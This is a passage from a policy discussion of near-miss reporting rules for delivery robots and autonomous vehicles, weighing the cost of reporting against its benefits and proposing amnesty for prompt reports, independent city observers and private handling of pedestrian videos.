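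### The case against heavy reporting

Reporting takes staff time, which a small company may not have. It can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, since a company that looks hard for near misses will report more of them than a careless competitor. If the paperwork delays a machine that is much safer than human drivers, as Waymo's cars appear to be for pedestrians, people could get hurt during the delay.

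The cost of reporting is a good reason to keep the routine report short. Robots already record most of the necessary data, and companies that bill for each delivery can use their billing records to count deliveries. Waiting until something goes wrong may not be cheaper. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA made twelve requests, some covering three years of complaints, and threatened penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer.

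Getting companies to report near misses honestly is harder. A city could promise not to penalise a company for near misses it reports promptly, and penalise it for those it hides. It could also use its own observers to compare companies, because they count near misses the same way for everyone. The city can publish the counts but keep the videos for investigators and the people who were hurt, since the pedestrians in them never agreed to be filmed.
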